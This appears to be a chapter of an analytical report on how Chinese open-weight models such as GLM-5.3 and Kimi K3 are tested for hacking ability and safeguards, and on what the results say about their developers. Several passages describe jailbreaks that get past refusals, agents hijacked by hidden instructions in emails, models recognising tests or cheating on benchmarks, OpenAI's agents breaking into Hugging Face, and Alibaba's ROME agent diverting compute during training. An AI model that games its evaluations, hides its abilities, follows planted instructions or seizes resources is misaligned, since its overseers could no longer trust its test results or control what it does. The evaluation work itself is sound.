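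Z.ai was only partly surprised by the model's cyber ability. It wrote in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that this ability had "developed faster than we expected", but Axios reports that the company had deliberately trained the model to find security flaws by practising in controlled environments. By Z.ai's figures, the model scored 84.5% for finding flaws, up from 77.2% for the previous model and slightly ahead of the best American models Z.ai tested. Its score for turning flaws into working attacks rose more than Z.ai wanted, from 24.4% to 54.4%, though the leading American model scored 78%.

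A careless developer could have made the same delay at little cost. Z.ai kept selling access to GLM-5.3 through its own servers, with subscriptions from $18 to $168 a month, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Customers who would have run the model themselves had to wait or pay Z.ai, so the company may even have gained from the delay. During the same two weeks, it published the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash. Z.ai did give something up by reserving the most sensitive attack features for vetted security partners. Its shares fell nearly 4% on the day of the announcement, but the analyst quoted by eWeek was worried about the company's losses, so the fall does not measure what the delay cost.

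Z.ai also chose the length of the delay before it had the results, and did not describe any finding that would have led it to wait longer or keep the weights private. A fixed two-week wait is about as easy for a careless developer as for a careful one. Waiting until the model passed a published test would be harder for the careless one, since its model might keep failing. *GLM-5.3* (2026), from the German AI site KIberblick, reports that the weights appeared on 28 August, after the announced date, so Z.ai may have allowed itself a little extra time.

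### After the weights came out

By 6 September, nine days after the release, Hugging Face showed 410,074 downloads. The number of users may be higher or lower, because one person can download a model many times and one copy can serve a whole company. With so many copies downloaded, Z.ai could no longer withdraw the model. Z.ai had also replaced the permissive MIT licence of the previous version. The new licence may restrain companies but will not restrain criminals. The model card gave detailed scores for coding and hacking, but no results from the two weeks of safety work.

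ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) lists three protections that Z.ai had described: screening of risky requests, monitoring of the model's activity, and training to refuse malicious tasks. The first two work only when the model runs on a server whose operator has installed them. Someone who downloads the weights gets only the refusal training, and can remove it with further training.

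Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, tested how well the protections held. In simulated attacks, simple techniques got past them between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Anthropic's protected models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells closed models in competition with Z.ai and has accused other Chinese developers of copying it. Anthropic also keeps its models on its own servers, where it can screen every request, so part of the gap comes from Z.ai's decision to publish the weights and not from careless work during the two weeks. But Z.ai had acknowledged on the day of the announcement, before it published the weights, that it would not be able to control how people changed or used the model.

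A careful developer could have weighed the risks against the benefit to defenders, who also need capable models, and still released the weights. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face investigated the breach with Z.ai's previous model because American models had refused to help. It would be easier to believe that Z.ai weighed the risks and benefits if it had published its reasoning.

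Another possible explanation is that Z.ai delayed the release for publicity, since calling a model too good at hacking to release immediately advertises its ability. Z.ai announced the delay together with the model's test scores, a service that scans software for flaws, and a public ledger of 2,436 flaws its models had found. Anthropic had already drawn worldwide attention in April by restricting a model for the same reason. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to Z.ai's announcement with a warning that linked to its launch page, which brought Z.ai publicity whether or not it had planned this. However, Z.ai also limited features that some customers would have paid for, and made the unflattering admission that training had produced more hacking ability than intended.

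The two readings can both be true, and an analyst can weigh the evidence without settling Z.ai's motives. If half of careful developers with such a model would announce a delay like this, compared with a quarter of careless ones, an analyst who began with a 33% estimate of good practice would move to 50%. If 30% of careful developers that delayed would still release a model with such weak protections, compared with 80% of careless ones, the estimate would then fall to 27%. An analyst who thinks Anthropic overstated the weakness might use a likelihood ratio of 0.6 instead of 0.375 and end at 38%. Either way, the delay and what followed roughly cancel out, so an analyst who stopped reading on 14 August would have rated Z.ai's practice too highly.

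Z.ai seems to have decided on the delay itself. Three days after the announcement, Webster (2026) wrote in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing had continued to allow open releases and had not decided how to balance openness against control. Xi Jinping had called for both in July. If the CAC had privately ordered it, the delay would be evidence about the regulator's seriousness, not Z.ai's.

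### What Moonshot took out

In October, Moonshot gave up some of the hacking ability of its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that the company removed hacking-related data from the model's training material and from the simulated environments in which it practised, while keeping general coding skills. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures.

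This is better evidence than a delay for two reasons. A delay is temporary, whereas Moonshot shipped a product that was permanently worse at something some customers want. The limit also remains when someone downloads the weights, which Moonshot published in November as planned. A downloader can switch off a filter in minutes, but has to find suitable data and train the model further to teach it a skill it never learned well.

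The reduction was modest, though, and the model was still better at hacking than its predecessor. Moonshot said it aimed not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". If that frontier includes the closed American models, a Chinese open-weight model could meet this aim and still be far stronger than any earlier open-weight model. Outsiders can test K3.1 Pro, but they can't confirm the 9.5-point sacrifice, because only Moonshot has the other version.

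Fear of the government is another possible motive. About a week earlier, China had proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting tools that find software flaws. Developers choose training data well before a launch, so the published draft probably came too late to cause the decision, but Moonshot may have known that similar rules were coming. If so, the decision would show that rules on hacking ability can change what a Chinese developer builds.

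### A rule for releasing weights

GLM-5.3 was released without a stated rule, but DeepSeek has since published one. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策* (Liu, 2026) summarises the policy of 3 December 2026, which covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

DeepSeek will place each unreleased model in one of three tiers for each risk. A model below the strongest existing open-weight model is L1, and DeepSeek may publish it after the applicable safety tests. A model that matches or beats the strongest open-weight model is L2, or L3 if it also matches or beats the best models that companies keep on their own servers. Publishing the weights of an L2 or L3 model requires approval from an ethics committee with at least seven members, drawn from management, safety, legal, product and other teams. For L3, DeepSeek must also show a sufficient margin between the remaining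 risk and its red lines. It will test every model intended for open release without server-side protections, since downloaders won't have them.

DeepSeek's policy would have required more for GLM-5.3 than Z.ai described. Z.ai scored the model L3 at finding flaws and L2 at building attacks, so its tier under the policy would have depended on which test DeepSeek chose. The decision would have gone to the committee under either tier.

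A model's tier also depends on what competitors have released. Now that anyone can download GLM-5.3, a slightly weaker DeepSeek model would count as L1 for cyberattacks and would not have to go to the committee. Before August, the same model would have been L2 if it was stronger than the open models then available. DeepSeek could correctly argue that any single release of this kind gives attackers little they do not already have, but if every developer reasons this way, one careless release loosens the standard for all of them.

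DeepSeek's policy was only days old at the start of December, and its committee consists mainly of company staff, with outside experts invited when necessary. Outsiders can watch for DeepSeek offering a model through its website while withholding the weights. If DeepSeek gave the committee's decision as the reason while a competitor was winning customers with an open model, that would be a costly signal, unlike Z.ai's two weeks.

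## Testing Chinese AI models: state, independent and foreign evaluators

When a Chinese developer publishes a model's weights, outsiders can download them, run the model on their own computers and test it as often as they like without the developer's permission. American inspectors in Chinese drug plants had much less freedom because they needed visas and usually gave notice.

### Sampling a model and sampling a drug

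The closest equivalent in the drug trade is to buy a company's tablets abroad and analyse them. Because tablets vary, a laboratory would have to test about 300 and find nothing wrong to be 95% confident that fewer than 1% are bad, by the same 3 ÷ n rule that gave the upper bound for reactor events. Official copies of an open-weight model are identical, and a tester can confirm that a copy matches by computing a short fingerprint of the file, so one copy is enough. The uncertainty comes instead from the choice of test questions, because a model that handles 300 dangerous requests well might fail on the next one, and nobody can list everything that users will ask.

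Foreign drug inspectors saw only the firms that exported, and those firms could make better tablets for export than for sale at home. Foreign evaluators of Chinese AI models, by contrast, can download the same published model files as people in China. But developers choose which models to publish, and many people in China use a company's own app, which can add filters that the file lacks.

Altered copies are a bigger problem. Anyone can compress a model, train it further or remove its refusals, then pass the result on, much as a counterfeiter sells tablets under a known brand. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models for the US Commerce Department, dealt with compression in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). It downloaded the weights of Z.ai's June model and ran a compressed version on its own servers, because Z.ai appeared to serve that version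 to customers. To check that compression had not damaged the model, it reproduced two scores that Z.ai had published. It did not test any copy with the refusals removed, so its safeguard results apply only to the official model with its refusals intact.

Testing the largest models also takes money. Irregular, a private security laboratory, ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, and its paper *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* gives the model's size as 750 billion parameters. At one byte each, the parameters alone would need six of Nvidia's H200 chips. A university department could rent those, but few shoppers or journalists could arrange their own tests of such a model, the way Chinese parents did when they took their children's blood to another province.

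### CAICT's fifteen models

CAICT, a think tank under China's industry ministry, has run an AI safety benchmark since April 2024. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding translates and discusses its results in his newsletter, ChinAI. According to the newsletter's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, CAICT assessed 15 models that write code in July 2025. It rated one "controllable risk", three low risk, nine medium risk and two high risk. Nine of the models came from Alibaba, four from Zhipu (Z.ai) and two from DeepSeek.

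A state body that only wanted to flatter Chinese companies would not have rated 11 of 15 models as medium or high risk. But CAICT did not say which models got which rating, so no company paid for a bad result. The totals still allow some deductions:

| Company | Models tested | Could be high risk | Could be medium or high risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 9 | 0 to 2 | 5 to 9 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 4 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 4 |
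| DeepSeek | 2 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 |

Only four models were rated better than medium risk, so at least five of Alibaba's nine were not. Both of DeepSeek's models could have been rated high risk, or neither, so the table gives no information about that company. The table would be almost no help to a buyer choosing between the three companies.

CAICT also reported that an unnamed Chinese reasoning model, released in 2025, produced harmful content at a rate 200% higher when testers tried to provoke it. The rate tripled, but it could have gone from 1% to 3% or from 30% to 90%. CAICT did name the model in one test, run with Ant Group, a financial technology company affiliated with Alibaba. They found that 6% of the reasoning by DeepSeek's R1 touched on sensitive categories. Alibaba competes with DeepSeek, so naming R1 isn't much evidence that CAICT has become more open.

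Outsiders can also wrongly assume that CAICT tests only what they have seen it publish. In ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, Ding noted that CAICT's benchmark seemed to have shrunk. It had begun with topics such as a model's desire for power, but the updates he saw reported only hallucinations, in which a model makes things up. A few weeks later he corrected himself after finding coding assessments in a different CAICT report. Ding is a specialist who reads the documents in Chinese and still missed a whole round of testing, so other foreigners should be slow to conclude that the Chinese state does not test for something.

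For 2026, CAICT invited companies to register for tests in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publicise results. The tests cover coding models, agents and AI smartphones, among other things. Certificates identify who passed, which is an improvement, but a company that expects to fail can choose not to register. The drug regulator's 2015 campaign avoided this weakness because it started from a list of every pending application and published the withdrawals. CAICT could similarly list all the well-known models and mark those whose makers declined testing.

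Other state bodies have also taken up testing. In December 2025 the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center set out how to test AI for risks in a white paper, according to a report on Huanqiu, a Chinese news site. The white paper covers methods, not the performance of particular models. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory goes further into frontier risks than the CAC's pre-launch standard, with tests of hacking, biological and chemical risks, manipulation, deception, self-replication, collusion between models and uncontrolled AI research. In its January 2026 governance report, CAICT admits that safety testing is becoming harder. Chinese state testers evidently know what foreign researchers worry about, but none of them has made public whether a bad result has ever stopped a release.

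### A monitor in Beijing

Concordia AI, unlike CAICT, names the models it tests. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, launched in late 2025, tracks 15 leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. It covers hacking, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control. Concordia runs existing benchmarks on each model to calculate a capability score, which measures what the model could do if misused, and a safety score, which measures how well it refuses harmful requests or otherwise behaves safely. It combines the two into a risk index, so a highly capable model with weak safeguards gets the worst result.

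The first report found that the highest index on record had risen over the previous year by 31% for hacking, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. A record can never fall, so these figures do not show that the typical model became more dangerous. The indices for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax rose early in the year and then fell in every domain but loss of control. Tencent's Hunyuan models rose steeply on the biology index, and Grok, from the American company xAI, rose sharply on loss of control.

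By the first quarter of 2026 the trends had diverged among developers worldwide. Concordia AI summed up that quarter's report as "Misuse Safeguards Improve while Loss-of-control Safety Stagnates". This fits China's rules, since the CAC's standard makes developers train their models to refuse banned requests but does not test for loss of control. But American developers face different rules, so if their models followed the same pattern, Chinese regulation cannot be the main cause.

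The loss-of-control half also rests on weaker measurements. Testers can ask a model dangerous chemistry questions to see whether it refuses, but they can't safely let it escape human control to see whether it would. Concordia therefore uses stand-ins such as honesty, reasoning that a dishonest model might misrepresent its abilities or plans. In the first report, only four models scored above 80 points for honesty, and 30% scored below 50. Honesty probably matters for control, but a model could answer test questions truthfully and still ignore an instruction to stop.

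Concordia describes the platform as an effort to evaluate models independently, and it is more independent than any developer because it does not build models. But it depends on good relations with Chinese institutions, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory, with which it wrote a risk framework, and as a Beijing organisation it could suffer for embarrassing a national champion. It nevertheless rated OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as consistently low risk and criticised Tencent's by name. An organisation trying to please officials would be unlikely to publish those findings, so they deserve more trust than praise of Chinese models from Concordia would. Much of the platform uses public benchmarks, which lets others repeat the work but also lets developers train for the test, much as Sanlu's suppliers gamed the nitrogen test for protein in milk.

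### Washington tests DeepSeek

CAISI, which is part of the standards agency NIST, released its first large study of Chinese models in September 2025. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks (NIST, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*). When given overtly malicious requests combined with a common technique for getting past refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, complied with 94% of them, while the American models complied with 8%.

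CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an agent reads an email or document containing an attacker's hidden instructions and follows them instead of its user's. In a simulated office, agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow the hidden instructions as agents running on the American frontier models. Some hijacked agents sent phishing emails or passed on login details.

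The study had an obvious political purpose. President Trump's AI Action Plan had ordered evaluations of Chinese models, and the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented this one as showing that "American AI dominates". On one measure, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did. That matters to a foreign newspaper thinking of using DeepSeek. But it is worthless as evidence of careless practice, because a developer in China has to satisfy the CAC on political content, and the most careful one might score worst on this measure.

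The hijacking result is harder to dismiss. A gap of 12 to 1 is too large to come from a slight bias in the choice of tests, and DeepSeek's weights were public, so Chinese laboratories could have tried to disprove CAISI's finding. But the result is for R1-0528, which DeepSeek released in May 2025 and had replaced with the much stronger V4 series by spring 2026.

In June 2026 *Red Lines*, the report on Chinese AI from the Center for a New American Security, stated such a result more broadly than the evidence supported. It said that DeepSeek-based agents "are 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions" than American ones. The finding was about one model, by then a year old, but the present tense makes it read as a claim about DeepSeek's models in general. The report also gives the ratio without the underlying rates. The ratio would be 12 if DeepSeek-based agents obeyed attackers 12%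 of the time and American ones 1%, or if the rates were 60% and 5%. A company could perhaps tolerate a 12% rate but certainly not a 60% rate.

Daniel Remler also reasonably complains that, when he wrote, the Commerce Department had published only three assessments of Chinese models, weeks or months after the models came out. He wants one within 72 hours of each release. Faster publication would help people decide whether to install a model, but it would also mean running fewer tests, as happened with the next models.

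### One model, four testers

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. Within weeks, CAISI, Irregular, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, had tested it. None of the Chinese drugs or dairy products in the earlier cases got this much foreign attention before anyone fell ill.

In its report of 8 July, CAISI compared the model with American ones on two software engineering tests, the public SWE-Bench Verified and PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private so that developers cannot train on it. The scores are percentages.

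| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (public) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| PortBench (private) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 |

GLM-5.2 was 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public test and 36 behind on the private one, while its gap with Claude Opus 4.8 grew only from 12 points to 19. Questions from the public test may have leaked into the Chinese models' training data, but this is unproven, and the tests measure different skills. The private test does undermine Z.ai's statement that its model's coding ability lay roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, because GLM-5.2 did significantly worse on PortBench than the older Opus 4.6.

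The results for safeguards were mixed. The model refused most of CAISI's 30 plainly malicious requests for help with hacking, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 published techniques for getting past refusals. It refused none of 10 longer tasks that required building working attacks on software but stated no bad intent. With so few tasks, the true refusal rate for this kind of work could still be as high as 26%. On sensitive biology questions, the model answered less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. CAISI scored the biology answers for compliance and detail but not for correctness, so this result doesn't show how much an attacker would learn.

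Published hijacking attacks never succeeded against GLM-5.2. When CAISI used software to search for new attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed ones. Any developer has a commercial reason to prevent hijacking, because an agent that obeys strangers' emails harms the paying customer. Refusing a biology question, by contrast, mostly protects people who will never buy the product. GLM-5.2 did better on hijacking, where its customers would notice, than on biology. Chinese food exporters also did better where their customers would notice.

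UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* examined how long defenders have before the abilities of the best closed models become available to everyone. The institute gave GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro five attempts at each of 70 hacking tasks, which ranged from ones a technically minded beginner could solve to ones for experts. GLM-5.2 performed like the best American models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro like one released five months earlier. On a longer test, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 matched a model almost seven months older. For most of 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months. Refusals hardly interfered with the tests.

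UK AISI and CAISI both found GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6. The two findings are not fully independent, because CAISI ran its tests in software that UK AISI wrote, and the two institutes work together closely. But they answer to different governments, and UK AISI had no instruction to show that American AI dominates.

The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or biology tasks set by the nonprofit SaferAI. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish its hacking benchmark on that model. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most malicious requests, but their harmful purpose was explicit. Together, these results suggest that GLM-5.2 reacts more to the wording of a request than to the work it involves.

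American models can be harder for outsiders to examine than Chinese ones, and SaferAI's trouble with Claude is one example. CAISI measured the American models' full hacking ability on versions that lack the companies' outer layer of safeguards and are not available to the public. A Chinese evaluator would need Anthropic's or OpenAI's help to check those figures, whereas anyone can rerun the tests of the Chinese models.

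### When the weights are missing

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 through its own service and promised the weights by 27 July. The American and British institutes tested the model in between. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published on 23 July, explains that they could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. Their estimate of its overall hacking ability came from a single benchmark of 41 software flaws, so it had a wider margin of error than the estimates for other models.

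On that benchmark Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Two weeks earlier, CAISI had reported a score of 21.4% for GLM-5.2 on the same benchmark, with a standard error of 0.9. CAISI ran both tests, so some change in the set-up or scoring must have moved the result by more than the stated error would suggest. This discrepancy is too small to change the ranking of the two Chinese models, but an analyst should ignore differences of two or three points between reports.

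In the simulated network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in 1 of 10 attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The institutes add that the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a success there doesn't mean the model could break into a well-run company.

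A week of testing without the weights produced a useful ranking and a rough number. Remler's 72 hours would usually produce less. Developers can also delay evaluators by withholding weights, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3 in August. CAISI published its assessment on 17 September, 20 days after the weights came out, and found GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, according to Fasano and colleagues. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, so it helps that a government laboratory could examine the same weights.

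This access depends on Chinese policy. Shen (2026), in *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, reported in July that analysts thought a regulatory shift might be imminent as Chinese models caught up with the best American ones. Beijing would have sound safety reasons to restrict the most dangerous weights, since developers cannot recall them once released, but doing so would deprive foreign evaluators of their best evidence about Chinese AI safety.

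### A model that recognises the test

In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and run more cleanly during them. An AI model that can tell it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness, may likewise behave more safely during the test, even if no one programmed it to.

Suppose a model does something harmful in 10% of the real situations that tempt it to, and always behaves well when it recognises a test. Then

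measured rate = true rate × (1 − share of tests recognised)

Suppose a model misbehaves 10% of the time in real use but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, evaluators will measure a rate of 2%. If its successor misbehaves just as often in real use but recognises 95% of tests, they will measure 0.5% and report that the developer has made the model four times safer. More capable models are likely to be better at spotting artificial situations, so improving test results, including Concordia's trend in misuse safeguards, may partly reflect better test recognition rather than safer behaviour. This affects American models as much as Chinese ones.

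A model that recognizes it is being tested may also hide what it can do, which lowers its capability score. Models can raise their scores by cheating, which means seeking a good score in ways the testers did not intend. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in its evaluations of frontier models. A benchmark score may therefore be too low or too high, and the score alone does not show which.

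One remedy is to give a model the same task twice and change only a detail that should not matter. Booz Allen Hamilton, a consultancy that does much of its business with the US government, used a version of this method in May 2026. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* describes more than 2,800 trials on four Chinese coding models and one American one, which tested how the models respond when the user appears to work for the US government. Evaluators could look for evaluation awareness in the same way, by varying how artificial a task looks. If the trials were divided equally, each model had about 560. By the 3 ÷ n rule, a behaviour that never appeared in 560 trials could still occur as often as about once in 190. If the behaviour depended on a detail that the testers never varied, running more trials would not reveal it.

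Open weights also help evaluators deal with models that recognize when they are being tested. A researcher who has the weights can examine a model's internal activity as it answers, look for patterns that accompany the recognition of a test, suppress them and see whether the model then behaves worse. Outsiders cannot do this with a closed model such as GPT-5.5, so they can study GLM-5.2 more thoroughly in this respect too. UK AISI says some of its own work on model transparency requires access to weights.

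### From the product to the developer

These tests measure a product, but they are also evidence of how carefully its developer works, most directly when they check the developer's own claims. CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two benchmarks, but its results did not support Z.ai's broader claim about coding. Suppose, with invented figures, that outside tests confirm the claims of 90% of careful developers and 60% of careless ones. The likelihood ratio for a careful developer over a careless one is then only 1.5 when a claim is confirmed, and 0.1 ÷ 0.4, or 0.25, when a claim fails. Z.ai's coding claim was more like marketing than a false safety record, so its ratio should be closer to 1. A developer that understated its model's hacking ability should get a lower ratio.

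A developer's omissions can also be informative. Z.ai published no results of its own for hacking, hijacking or safeguards when it launched GLM-5.2. Two months later it published detailed hacking scores for GLM-5.3 and gave them as the reason for delaying the release of the weights. Foreign tests of GLM-5.2 had appeared between the two announcements, and they may have convinced Z.ai that outsiders would measure its models' hacking ability anyway. If so, foreign testing can improve disclosure as well as detect its absence, just as foreign inspections may have improved the drug plants that exported. The timing fits, but Z.ai might have done the same without the foreign tests.

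Weak refusals reveal less about an open-weight developer's safety practice than about a closed developer's. People who download an open-weight model can remove its refusals, so a careful developer might reasonably concentrate on keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data. Evaluators could test for this by measuring a model's dangerous knowledge as well as its refusals, and by repeating the test on successive versions. This could partly check Moonshot's account of what it left out of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

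Testing a downloaded model cannot show whether the company secures its servers, whether anyone there can delay a launch, or what the company does when an engineer reports a problem. For example, DeepSeek could release a model that passed every foreign test in the same week that it left a database open to the internet. The Future of Life Institute tries to grade companies on such practices in its index, mostly from what they disclose.

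Outside evaluators also cannot directly observe what happens before release, because they test the version a company releases after its final training. By then the company's engineers may have spent months using earlier versions, with wide access to its systems, to write code and run experiments. Alibaba's ROME agent diverted computing power during training, before there was a product to download. Open weights don't help outsiders detect such incidents, and a laboratory in Maryland or London would learn of them only if the developer noticed and disclosed them.
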